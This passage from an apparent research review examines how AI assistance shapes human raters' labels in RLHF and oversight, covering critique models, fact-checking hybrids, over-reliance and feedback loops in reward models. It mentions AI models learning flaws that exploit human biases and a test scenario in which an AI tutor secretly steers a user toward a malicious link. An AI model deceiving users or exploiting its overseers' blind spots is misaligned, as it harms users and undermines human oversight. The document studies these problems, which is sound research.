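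Detectors also examine only the wording. A reviewer may read a paper closely, decide that it is weak and have a chatbot write up the reasons. Another may ask the chatbot what is wrong with the paper and put its objections into their own words. To a detector, the first review would look AI-written and the second human-written, although the first contains more of the reviewer's own judgment. The second is the concern for misattributed authorship, because it presents the chatbot's judgment as the reviewer's.

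It is hard to tell whether AI help makes verdicts better or worse, because there is rarely an answer key. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) examine ten common criteria for judging papers and find that only one, whether a paper reports everything it should, has a fairly reliable answer when the decision is due. Novelty and significance have none, and Wang and colleagues add that more agreement among a few reviewers wouldn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* cites work by Russo Latona and others that linked AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and acceptance rates. Without an answer key, the higher scores could mean that the chatbots were too generous or that unassisted reviewers were too harsh. Those reviews may also become training data, since developers build automated reviewers from past human reviews.

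*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 that shows how an organisation can give experts AI help and still measure its effect. The conference received 11,603 papers, and an AI system sent feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. For some papers, no reviewer received feedback. The feedback arrived about an hour after a reviewer submitted a first version, and only that reviewer and the conference's chairs could see it. Reviewers knew that a language model had written it, and they could revise the review or leave it unchanged.

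The first version records what the reviewer thought before the AI feedback, and the reviews without feedback show how much people would have revised anyway. An ordinary labelling platform could collect both. However, the ICLR system commented on common faults in the reviews, such as uninformative remarks, and was not meant to tell reviewers what to think of a paper. A suggested verdict influences raters much more strongly than this kind of feedback.

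## How AI help affects raters who judge difficult outputs

Shi and colleagues pointed out that when raters miss a flaw in a model's answers, training can reward work that only looks good. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that the model might then learn systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as its accuracy improved, which made them harder for raters to spot.

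AI help can solve the problem of judging difficult outputs only if a flaw is easier to check than to find, as with the suspect lines in Shah and colleagues' contract example. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption of the approach. The assumption fails when a complaint is false but refuting it takes as much expertise as judging the original answer.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the story was a tribute to a quiet king who did every job himself and turned out to be "Minecraft Steve". The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

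Raters who saw the model's critiques reported about 50 percent more flaws than raters who worked alone. Assisted raters also found the planted flaws 50 percent more often in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading.

Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model. For every two flaws that an unassisted rater reported, an assisted rater reported about three, two from the model and one of their own. Assisted raters didn't necessarily stop trying, since the model probably listed some flaws they would have found anyway. But a dataset that stored all three flaws as human feedback would misattribute the two that came from the model.

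Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even their large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. A rater could therefore be wrong to take a short critique as a sign that the rest of an answer is fine.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code from OpenAI's training data. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and knowing where the bug was made the ranking easier. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

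One task was to write a function that opens files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name could get past the check. It also flagged that the function could not write to files, though the task did not require this. A rater who uses such a critique has to distinguish the security flaw from the minor complaint.

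The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the programming libraries.

To test AI assistance, the researchers gave contractors a review form with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the results for bugs that raters had caught earlier in ordinary training data.

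| | Contractor alone | Contractor with CriticGPT | CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Higher | About as high as with a contractor |
| Invented problems and nitpicks | Fewest | In between | Most |
| How often judges preferred it to a contractor's critique | – | 60.4% | 62.8% |

The human-AI team therefore beat the contractor alone but did not clearly beat the AI alone, since the difference between 60.4 and 62.8 percent is within the margin of error. The contractors mainly helped by removing some of CriticGPT's false complaints, so much of the content of an assisted critique came from CriticGPT.

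McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time.

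This suggests that raters miss a lot, but the comparison exaggerates how much. The 24 percent comes only from answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and those answers were probably worse than average. Nobody had an answer key to check the labels against, and OpenAI acknowledges that its raters sometimes label answers wrongly after reading about a problem the critic invented. Some of the 24 percent may therefore be mistakes that the critic caused.

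One experiment did have an answer key. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed an automatic test, and had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The critic was an early version that often missed the bugs, so a stronger one might help more. The result still matters because raters in RLHF also choose the better of two answers, and McAleese and colleagues had measured this only indirectly in their other experiments.

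OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to build critics like this into its labelling process. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would compare models trained with and without assisted feedback, but that this was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that it might not, because critics could remove some human biases from the labels and add new, consistent ones.

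### Dividing the work between raters and an AI

A developer can also use an AI's judgments without showing them to raters. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of hybridization before testing assistance. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave around the start of 2024. Three trained fact-checkers voted on whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority vote served as the correct answer.

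The researchers' AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched the answer key on 87.7 percent of the sentences. Individual raters recruited on Prolific matched it on 75.1 percent, and a majority vote of several raters matched it on 80.6 percent. Based on these averages, leaving the raters out would seem best.

But the AI was much less accurate on some sentences, and the researchers could tell in advance which ones. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was correct only 60.5 percent of the time, while the raters' majority vote was correct 71.3 percent of the time. When the researchers used the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent.

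That gain is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences they measured it on. The gain is also small because people supplied only about 15 percent of the labels.

### Ten versions of the same task

The AI assistant is wrong about two in five of the 280 uncertain sentences, and it is less accurate on them than the raters it is meant to help. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output, with several warnings that it could mislead them.

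The table shows how often raters were right in three of the groups. The 45 percent figure was calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences (%) | AI's verdict right (%) | AI's verdict wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

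Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed at random between "accurate" and "inaccurate". The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and these raters were not significantly more accurate overall than raters working alone.

The quotations helped less when the AI was right, but they were the only form of help that was useful in that case and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. A likely reason is that the AI can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, while raters who see only the sources can draw a better one. The researchers acknowledge that this exposes a weakness in how they measured over-reliance. They counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it had selected were accurate and useful.

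Most of the other groups fell between these patterns. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only a verdict did not do significantly worse, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that showing a verdict alone is harmless. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference.

Showing raters two write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor did measurable harm. This was a poor test of debate, though. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in any other group, so many may have ignored it.

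The best kind of help depends on how often the assistant is right. At the rates in the table, reasoning and verdicts would help raters more than quotations if the assistant were right more than about three-quarters of the time, as it was over all 1,918 sentences. With that help, raters would be right about 81 percent of the time across those sentences, less often than the AI alone. This estimate is rough, since raters might be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on other sentences. But it suggests that even when showing raters an accurate AI's verdict improves their labels, the developer can get better labels by using the AI alone.

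### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues then combined the two approaches by collecting more ratings of the uncertain sentences from people who saw the quotations and using their majority votes in the hybrid system. The system's accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, clearly better than the AI alone.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the quotations. The researchers compared the new ratings with unassisted ones from the first round, and people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the assisted raters had more practice.

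A later round allowed a fairer comparison, because assisted and unassisted raters came from the same pool at the same time. By then, people working alone judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. The hybrid system reached 90.3 percent with their votes and 90.5 percent with votes from raters who saw the quotations, so the quotations no longer made much difference.

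Once raters had practice, the most leading help made them less accurate. On the uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1 percent of the time alone and 70.0 percent when they saw everything, including the verdicts and the confidence score. This may have happened because their own judgment had improved but the verdicts still swayed them. A developer who tested the assistant only on newcomers would have missed this drop in accuracy.

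Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right, but those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Incentives had not reduced the loss of accuracy from a wrong chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment either. Raters also took longer per sentence with every version of the assistant than without it.

### Beyond fact-checking

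Fact-checking suits this kind of assistance because a short quotation can settle whether a claim is true. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of questions, 1,886 in total. Some required expert knowledge or a close reading of a long story, and others required judging whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent of the main test questions correctly, while a majority vote of Prolific participants was correct on 49.9 percent.

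Hybridization added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions about deceptive AIs, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Some of the "human" answers may also have come from AI. Xu and colleagues allowed participants to look things up with AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. If some participants used these tools, their mistakes would have resembled GPT-5-mini's more closely, and combining their answers with the model's would have helped less. The study therefore can't fully separate unassisted judgments from assisted ones.

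The researchers took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed 46 new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions used for testing, accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as GPT-5-mini's 37.7 percent. Participants adopted its suggestions 77 percent of the time when its main answer was right and 61 percent when that answer was wrong.

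| GPT-5-mini's main answer | Participants without suggestions (% right) | Participants with suggestions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.5 | 60.9 |
| Wrong | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, because the suggestions significantly helped only when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, participants did no worse with the suggestions than without them, so this is not over-reliance in the sense that Jain and colleagues measured. People working alone got about four in five of those questions wrong, so their accuracy could not fall much further. When the main answer was wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were right 22 percent of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9 percent of the time.

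Like the adoption rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments, the 61 percent probably includes many people who would have chosen the same wrong answers by themselves.

Individual questions give better evidence of harm. Xu and colleagues found 15 that most people working alone got right but most people shown two wrong suggestions got wrong. Some were about humour or how similar two films were. The researchers suggest that people had an advantage over the AI on such questions but trusted it too much. With only about three people per question, some majorities would have changed by chance. But if the explanation is right, it is worrying because raters in RLHF often have to make this kind of judgment.

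The order of the suggestions may have mattered too. On some of the hardest questions, participants overlooked a correct answer that GPT-5-mini had listed second, perhaps because the first suggestion had anchored them.

### When the assistant changes the question

Xu and colleagues also tested a method in which GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones. It answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to a participant, and then combined all the answers into a final answer. Shi and colleagues' labelling system divided work similarly.

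The method helped with some questions that required people to look up several separate facts, but it led to a wrong final answer on every question in the test about deceptive AIs. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a person to click a malicious link. Participants were supposed to decide whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious, but GPT-5-mini turned the task into ten questions about gardening, the apparent topic of the conversation, and none about the tutor.

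The assistant had already influenced the feedback by removing the question that needed a human answer, rather than by suggesting a verdict. A participant could have answered every gardening question correctly and without bias, and their answers would still not show that this question was missing.

### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

Most participants in these experiments had only a few minutes per question. People would probably catch more of an AI's mistakes if they could question it or do their own research. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Its questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly.

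In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent. They would have reached 75 percent by always accepting the answer the AI gave when asked directly.

Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, which was not a significant improvement overall. They did significantly better than the others when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. These results are more hopeful for opposing arguments than those of Jain and colleagues, perhaps because these participants had more time and could ask questions.

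In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer after the AI first gave a wrong one. In 20 of these, the AI had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself, worked out the right answer from its statements, or both. People can therefore sometimes judge an AI's claims on subjects they know little about. But, as Recchia and colleagues note, looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

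The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The freelancers with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested checks would have helped a non-expert.

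Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms one true claim in a wrong answer may start to trust its conclusion too. The effect persisted in a later group of participants, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly.

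The same result could come from honest checking that failed. Because GPT-4 was usually right, a person who checks several of its claims and finds no mistake has some reason to trust it more. To separate failed checking from confirmation bias, researchers would have to compare people who research the same questions with and without knowing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues had a small comparison group of ten people who used only web search. This group was right 73 percent of the time, so seeing GPT-4's answer made almost no difference to average accuracy.

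However, scores varied much more among the ten than among the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten got 90 and 88 percent, better than all of the 106, and two others got only 50 and 58 percent. Nearly all of the 106 scored close to 74 percent. Ten people are too few to be sure, but we would expect this pattern if most of the 106 largely followed GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time.

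### Why earlier results looked better

In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

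That strategy is sensible and improves labels. But it works only as long as people have information that the model lacks, so it becomes less useful as models learn more. It also doesn't require anyone to evaluate the model's reasoning, which scalable oversight is supposed to make possible.

Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. This helps explain why Jain and colleagues' raters could help only on sentences where the AI was unsure. The AIs in these experiments are well behind today's best models. Better models would make fewer mistakes for raters to copy or correct.

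### Judging assistance without an answer key

Most of these experiments had an answer key, so the researchers could tell which raters learned something from the assistant and which accepted its mistakes.

Jain and colleagues' results imply that, on the 280 uncertain sentences, raters working alone agreed with the AI about 58 percent of the time. Agreement was about 62 percent among raters who saw quotations and 74 percent among those who also saw reasoning and verdicts. Based on the answer key, roughly 9 points of the 16-point difference between the last group and raters working alone came from mistakes that raters avoided thanks to the AI, and the rest came from mistakes they made because of it. Without the key, readers could attribute the whole difference to learning or to anchoring, depending on whether they trusted the AI.

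Even with an answer key, we can't tell whether a rater who gave the correct verdict copied it from the AI or checked the sources. The raters who saw only quotations provide more convincing evidence of learning, because they had no verdict to copy. Jain and colleagues also asked assisted raters how confident they were and how helpful they found the AI, but not whether they thought the judgment they gave was their own or the AI's.

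Jain and colleagues expect that, as AI improves, it will be harder to find experts who can supply reliable answer keys, and they suggest that there may already be no good way to get them for moral questions. The quality of a critique is also partly a matter of opinion. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug to judge against.

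In the ibuprofen case, a pharmacist could confirm that the drug interaction in the assistant's critique is real, but that wouldn't show that B is the better answer. The rater still has to decide whether the warning is worth the extra length. If the rater bases that decision on the critique too, no answer key can show whether the change was an improvement.

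## What a reward model learns from assisted labels

Suppose that 60 percent of raters would prefer answer A in the ibuprofen case if they worked alone. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns choices into rewards, then gives A an advantage of 0.41. Now the raters get an assistant that recommends B, and they follow it in half of all judgments. In the other half they choose as before, so A gets 60 percent of that half, or 30 percent of all votes. The fitted reward difference becomes ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. The reward model now scores B above A by about twice the margin A would have had without the assistant.

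These numbers are hypothetical, but the assistant would need far less influence than this to change the result. A and B tie when raters follow the assistant in one judgment out of six. The assistant has then changed only one label in ten, because raters would have chosen B anyway in four in ten of the judgments where they followed it. A stronger preference is harder to overturn. If 90 percent of raters preferred A, they would have to follow the assistant in four judgments out of nine to produce a tie.

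### Adding the assistant's preferences to the raters'

Raters don't always follow an assistant completely or ignore it completely. A more general formula lets its opinion count for more or less:

log-odds of preferring A = human reward difference + α × assistant's reward difference

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share of the votes to B's, and Bradley-Terry training fits this value as the reward difference between A and B. The human reward difference is what the reward model would have learned without the assistant. The assistant's reward difference is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B, and α is the weight that raters give it. If the human reward difference is 0.41, the assistant's is −2.5 and α is 0.5, the total is 0.41 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = −0.84, almost the same as in the first example.

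*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that, for formulas of this kind, training recovers exactly this sum given enough data. A reward model therefore learns to score each answer as the human reward plus α times the assistant's. If the assistant gives an extra point to every answer that tells the user to see a doctor, and α is 0.5, the reward model learns to give such answers an extra half point, even those that no rater saw.

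The formula simplifies by treating α as constant, although raters probably rely on an assistant more when they know little about the subject. If so, the assistant would influence the reward model's medical preferences more than its preferences about, say, jokes.

### Why the labels don't reveal the assistant's share

A developer who has only the assisted labels can't tell how much of a fitted difference came from the raters and how much from the assistant. A difference of −0.84 could come from raters who preferred A but gave some weight to an assistant that strongly favoured B, or from raters who preferred B themselves and ignored the assistant.

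Logging the assistant's recommendations does not solve this by itself. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study predictions that change the outcome they predict, such as a credit score that raises a borrower's interest rate and so makes default more likely. They prove that if the prediction is a fixed function of the case, no amount of data can separate its effect from that of the case without further assumptions. The same applies to an assistant that always recommends B for a particular pair of answers. No rater judges that pair with a different recommendation, so a model without the recommendation as an input can fit the labels just as well as a model with it.

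Randomly withholding the assistant's help breaks this link. In the example, raters choose A 60 percent of the time without help and about 30 percent of the time with it. This is a change of −1.25 in the log-odds, and dividing it by the assistant's −2.5 gives an α of 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lenders can hardly assign interest rates at random to measure their effects. Randomly hiding suggestions from raters is much easier to justify.

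They also describe ways to separate the two effects without randomness. One works when the assistant displays only a verdict. The verdict flips from A to B as the assistant's internal score crosses zero, but people's own preferences should hardly differ between pairs just above and just below zero. A sudden jump in the labels there would therefore come from the assistant. This method requires a record of the internal score, and without stronger assumptions it measures influence only on pairs that the assistant scores as nearly even. The other method assumes that the assistant's scores follow a more complicated pattern than people's preferences do, which would be hard to check.

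In simulations based on census income data, recording the prediction and using it in training worked well when one of these conditions held, but made the results worse when none did. All the methods need a record of the predictions, so they can't be used on a dataset that stores only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared influence

If half of all judgments follow the assistant, hiring 10,000 raters instead of 100 only gives the developer a more precise estimate of the wrong number, 30 percent.

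The general rule comes from the variance of an average. If n raters make unrelated errors with variance V, their average has variance V/n. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is V(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The panel is therefore only as good as a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent raters. Adding more raters never raises that equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown for information sources in general that a dependent group is equivalent to a smaller independent one. The 100 raters described earlier, who each moved halfway toward the score of an equally accurate assistant, have errors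 with a correlation of exactly 0.5, so they are worth about two independent raters.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for human raters who share an assistant. The available figures come from panels of AI judges, which often share training data and tendencies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

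*RoPoLL* (2026) reports that the average correlation among 13 AI judges was 0.49 on each of two human-labelled datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. At a correlation of 0.49, any number of judges would be worth at most about 2.0 independent ones. At 0.71, the limit is about 1.4.

Correlation between raters is a problem when they make the same errors, but not when they all choose A because it is plainly better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) therefore calculates the correlation between raters' errors, using a small set of comparisons with trusted labels. A developer could do the same for assisted raters on questions of fact, but would struggle to find trusted labels for questions of tone.

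### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on test pairs with their original labels.

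Wu estimates that swapping 16.3 percent of labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and that swapping 32.6 percent halved it in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model preferred the chosen answer, barely moved, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the problem. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent.

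A halved margin is less serious than it sounds, though, because random swaps pull every preference toward an even split without reversing it. An ideal reward model would still rank the answers correctly, and the developer could make up for the smaller margins by giving the reward more weight in the last step of training. Changes in ranking matter more, and there were some. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model picked a different winner from the clean model on 11 percent of test pairs, and with 30 percent swapped, on 20 percent. Two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would presumably disagree on some of these pairs too.

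Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and vanished at 50 percent, because labels swapped half the time contain no information. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the choices were steadily improving.

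The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. In separate tests, Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margin and the 30 percent with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model's choices differed from the clean model's on 40 percent of test pairs. Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, and the two models differed on 23 percent of test pairs.

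Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing more than their share to what a reward model learns. This explanation is incomplete, because in the training formula a reversed label on a clear pair changes the rewards more than one on a close pair. If the result holds for larger models, it is a problem for assisted labelling, because an assistant can probably change a rater's mind most easily when the two answers are close.

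However, Wu's random swaps are a poor model of an assistant's mistakes. The table uses calculated rather than experimental results to compare the swaps with the opening example, in which 60 percent of raters prefer A and the assistant recommends B.

| Share of judgments affected | A's share after random swaps | Reward difference | A's share when raters follow the assistant | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
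| 0% | 60% | +0.41 | 60% | +0.41 |
| 10% | 58% | +0.32 | 54% | +0.16 |
| 30% | 54% | +0.16 | 42% | −0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 30% | −0.85 |

Randomly swapped labels weaken the preference for A, while an assistant that consistently favours B reverses it. An assistant's unrelated mistakes on different pairs may partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers, will not, and the reward model can learn it like any other pattern.

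If the developer tested the reward model on newly collected comparisons, accuracy would be even less useful as a warning, because assisted labels inflate the scores of models that favor the same responses as the assistant.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the effect directly by having raters label the same pairs with and without an assistant, training a reward model on each set of labels, and comparing which answers the two models prefer. No published study appears to have done this. The claim that shifted labels produce a shifted reward model is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, because training adjusts the reward model to reproduce its labels. The size of the shift and how far it would spread to other questions are much less certain.

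The Skywork experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest, but the pairs its raters labelled with search engines and chatbots were different from the pairs they labelled without them, and the researchers compared only benchmark scores. A related test from the same project suggests that the raters did more than copy the chatbots. When language models alone checked the training pairs, the reward model's score rose by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when human raters checked them. Neither test can show whether the reward model also learned the chatbots' preferences.

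Other studies have run parts of the missing experiment, but without an AI assistant. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. Language models trained on the five sets of labels made considerably different predictions, so labelling conditions can affect the finished model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught groups of people different rules for comparing the same pairs of moves in a simple computer world, then learned a reward function from each group's choices. Replacing the lesson with an AI assistant would give almost exactly the missing experiment.

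*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested assistance with AI judges in place of people. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. When the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its solution, it became more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic reduced approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, and changed little how often the judge rejected correct ones. In the other two pairs the critic made no difference, partly because the judge summarised its objections without checking them.

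Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. The argument applies to labels that approve or reject a single answer. In a comparison, choosing the wrong answer also penalises the right one. The researchers measured only the labels' accuracy and did not train a model on them.

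### When the trained model becomes the next assistant

Developers can use a model trained on assisted labels to build the assistant for the next round of labelling. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) warns that errors people accept from an AI could then become embedded in the next generation of models. The Skywork project already has part of this loop. In its large second stage, the project kept existing labels without a further check whenever they matched the current reward model's predictions, and used language models to reassess the rest.

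Researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome "performative". Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a medical example. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. Training the next model on that case would strengthen the original prediction.

How much raters rely on an assistant determines whether the labelling loop corrects or strengthens the assistant's errors. Suppose raters weight the assistant's advice by λ and their own fixed views by 1 − λ, and each new model learns the resulting labels perfectly and becomes the next assistant. If the first assistant differs from the raters by some error, the labels contain λ times that error. The next assistant has this smaller error, so the next labels contain λ² times the original. Hardt proves the same result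 for language models trained repeatedly on a mixture of human text and their own output, where λ is the share of model output.

A mistake that the assistant makes only once therefore fades, while a bias added in every round accumulates toward a limit. Suppose the way developers turn the model into an assistant adds the same bias b to its advice each round, for example by making its critiques favour long answers. The labels then contain λb after one round, λb + λ²b after two, and so on, approaching λb/(1 − λ). The table shows both effects at several weights. The first, 0.37, is the average weight people gave to neutrally described advice in Bailey and colleagues' analysis.

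| Weight on the assistant (λ) | Initial error left after five rounds | Level at which a constant bias settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.7% | 0.6b |
| 0.5 | 3% | b |
| 0.8 | 33% | 4b |
| 0.9 | 59% | 9b |

At λ = 0.8, raters pass on less than the full bias in the first round, but the models end up with four times the full bias, so a developer who tested only one round would greatly underestimate the problem.

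Keeping old labels slows the correction. If λ = 0.8 and the developer trains only on the newest labels, an initial error halves about every three rounds. If the developer instead adds the same number of labels each round and trains on all the labels collected so far, Hardt's formula implies that the total number of rounds must eventually grow 32-fold for each further halving.

These results also assume that the assistant expresses its preference in proportion to how strong that preference is, which an assistant that shows only a verdict doesn't do. In the opening example, raters followed the assistant half the time and only 30 percent chose A. The reward model trained on those labels prefers B, so the next assistant again recommends B to everyone, and A's share stays at 30 percent in every round. If the first assistant had recommended A, the share would have stayed at 80 percent. Raters with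 the same views would therefore produce opposite reward models depending on which answer the first assistant recommended.

If the second assistant instead recommended A 30 percent of the time, in line with the labels, A's share would rise to 45 percent, then 52.5, then about 56, approaching the raters' own 60 percent. On this reasoning, an assistant that hides its uncertainty can make an early mistake permanent.

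In the additive formula with α, the loop usually ends with a reward model that favors the response the raters prefer, but too strongly. The reward difference settles at the raters' own difference divided by 1 − α. If α is 0.5, the raters' difference of 0.41 becomes 0.81, so a 60 percent preference looks like a 69 percent preference. If α is 1 or more, the rewards grow without limit, although Hardt shows that a strong enough penalty on large rewards prevents this.

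Hardt concludes more broadly that repeated training should eventually rank a website's items by quality, even if clicks depend 90 percent on how the model ranks the items and only 10 percent on their quality. The proof requires the model's influence to follow a simple formula, which the verdict-only assistant does not fit.

Hardt also shows that the influence can be measured without withholding help, because retraining changes the advice that raters get. Suppose three successive models give A reward differences of −2.5, −0.84 and −0.02. The difference rose by 1.66 and then by 0.82, about half as much, so α is about 0.5. The assistant therefore contributed 0.5 × −2.5 = −1.25 to the second model's −0.84, and subtracting that contribution leaves 0.41, the raters' own preference.

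### When people's views change too

That method works only if the raters' own preference stays the same. If a news story makes people impatient with long medical warnings and their preference rises from 0.41 to 0.8 between the two rounds of training, the third model gives A a difference of +0.38, and the developer would estimate α at about 0.74 instead of 0.5. Hardt acknowledges that changes over time can make the influence impossible to identify this way, although the first model's error still fades if people's views change for reasons unrelated to it.

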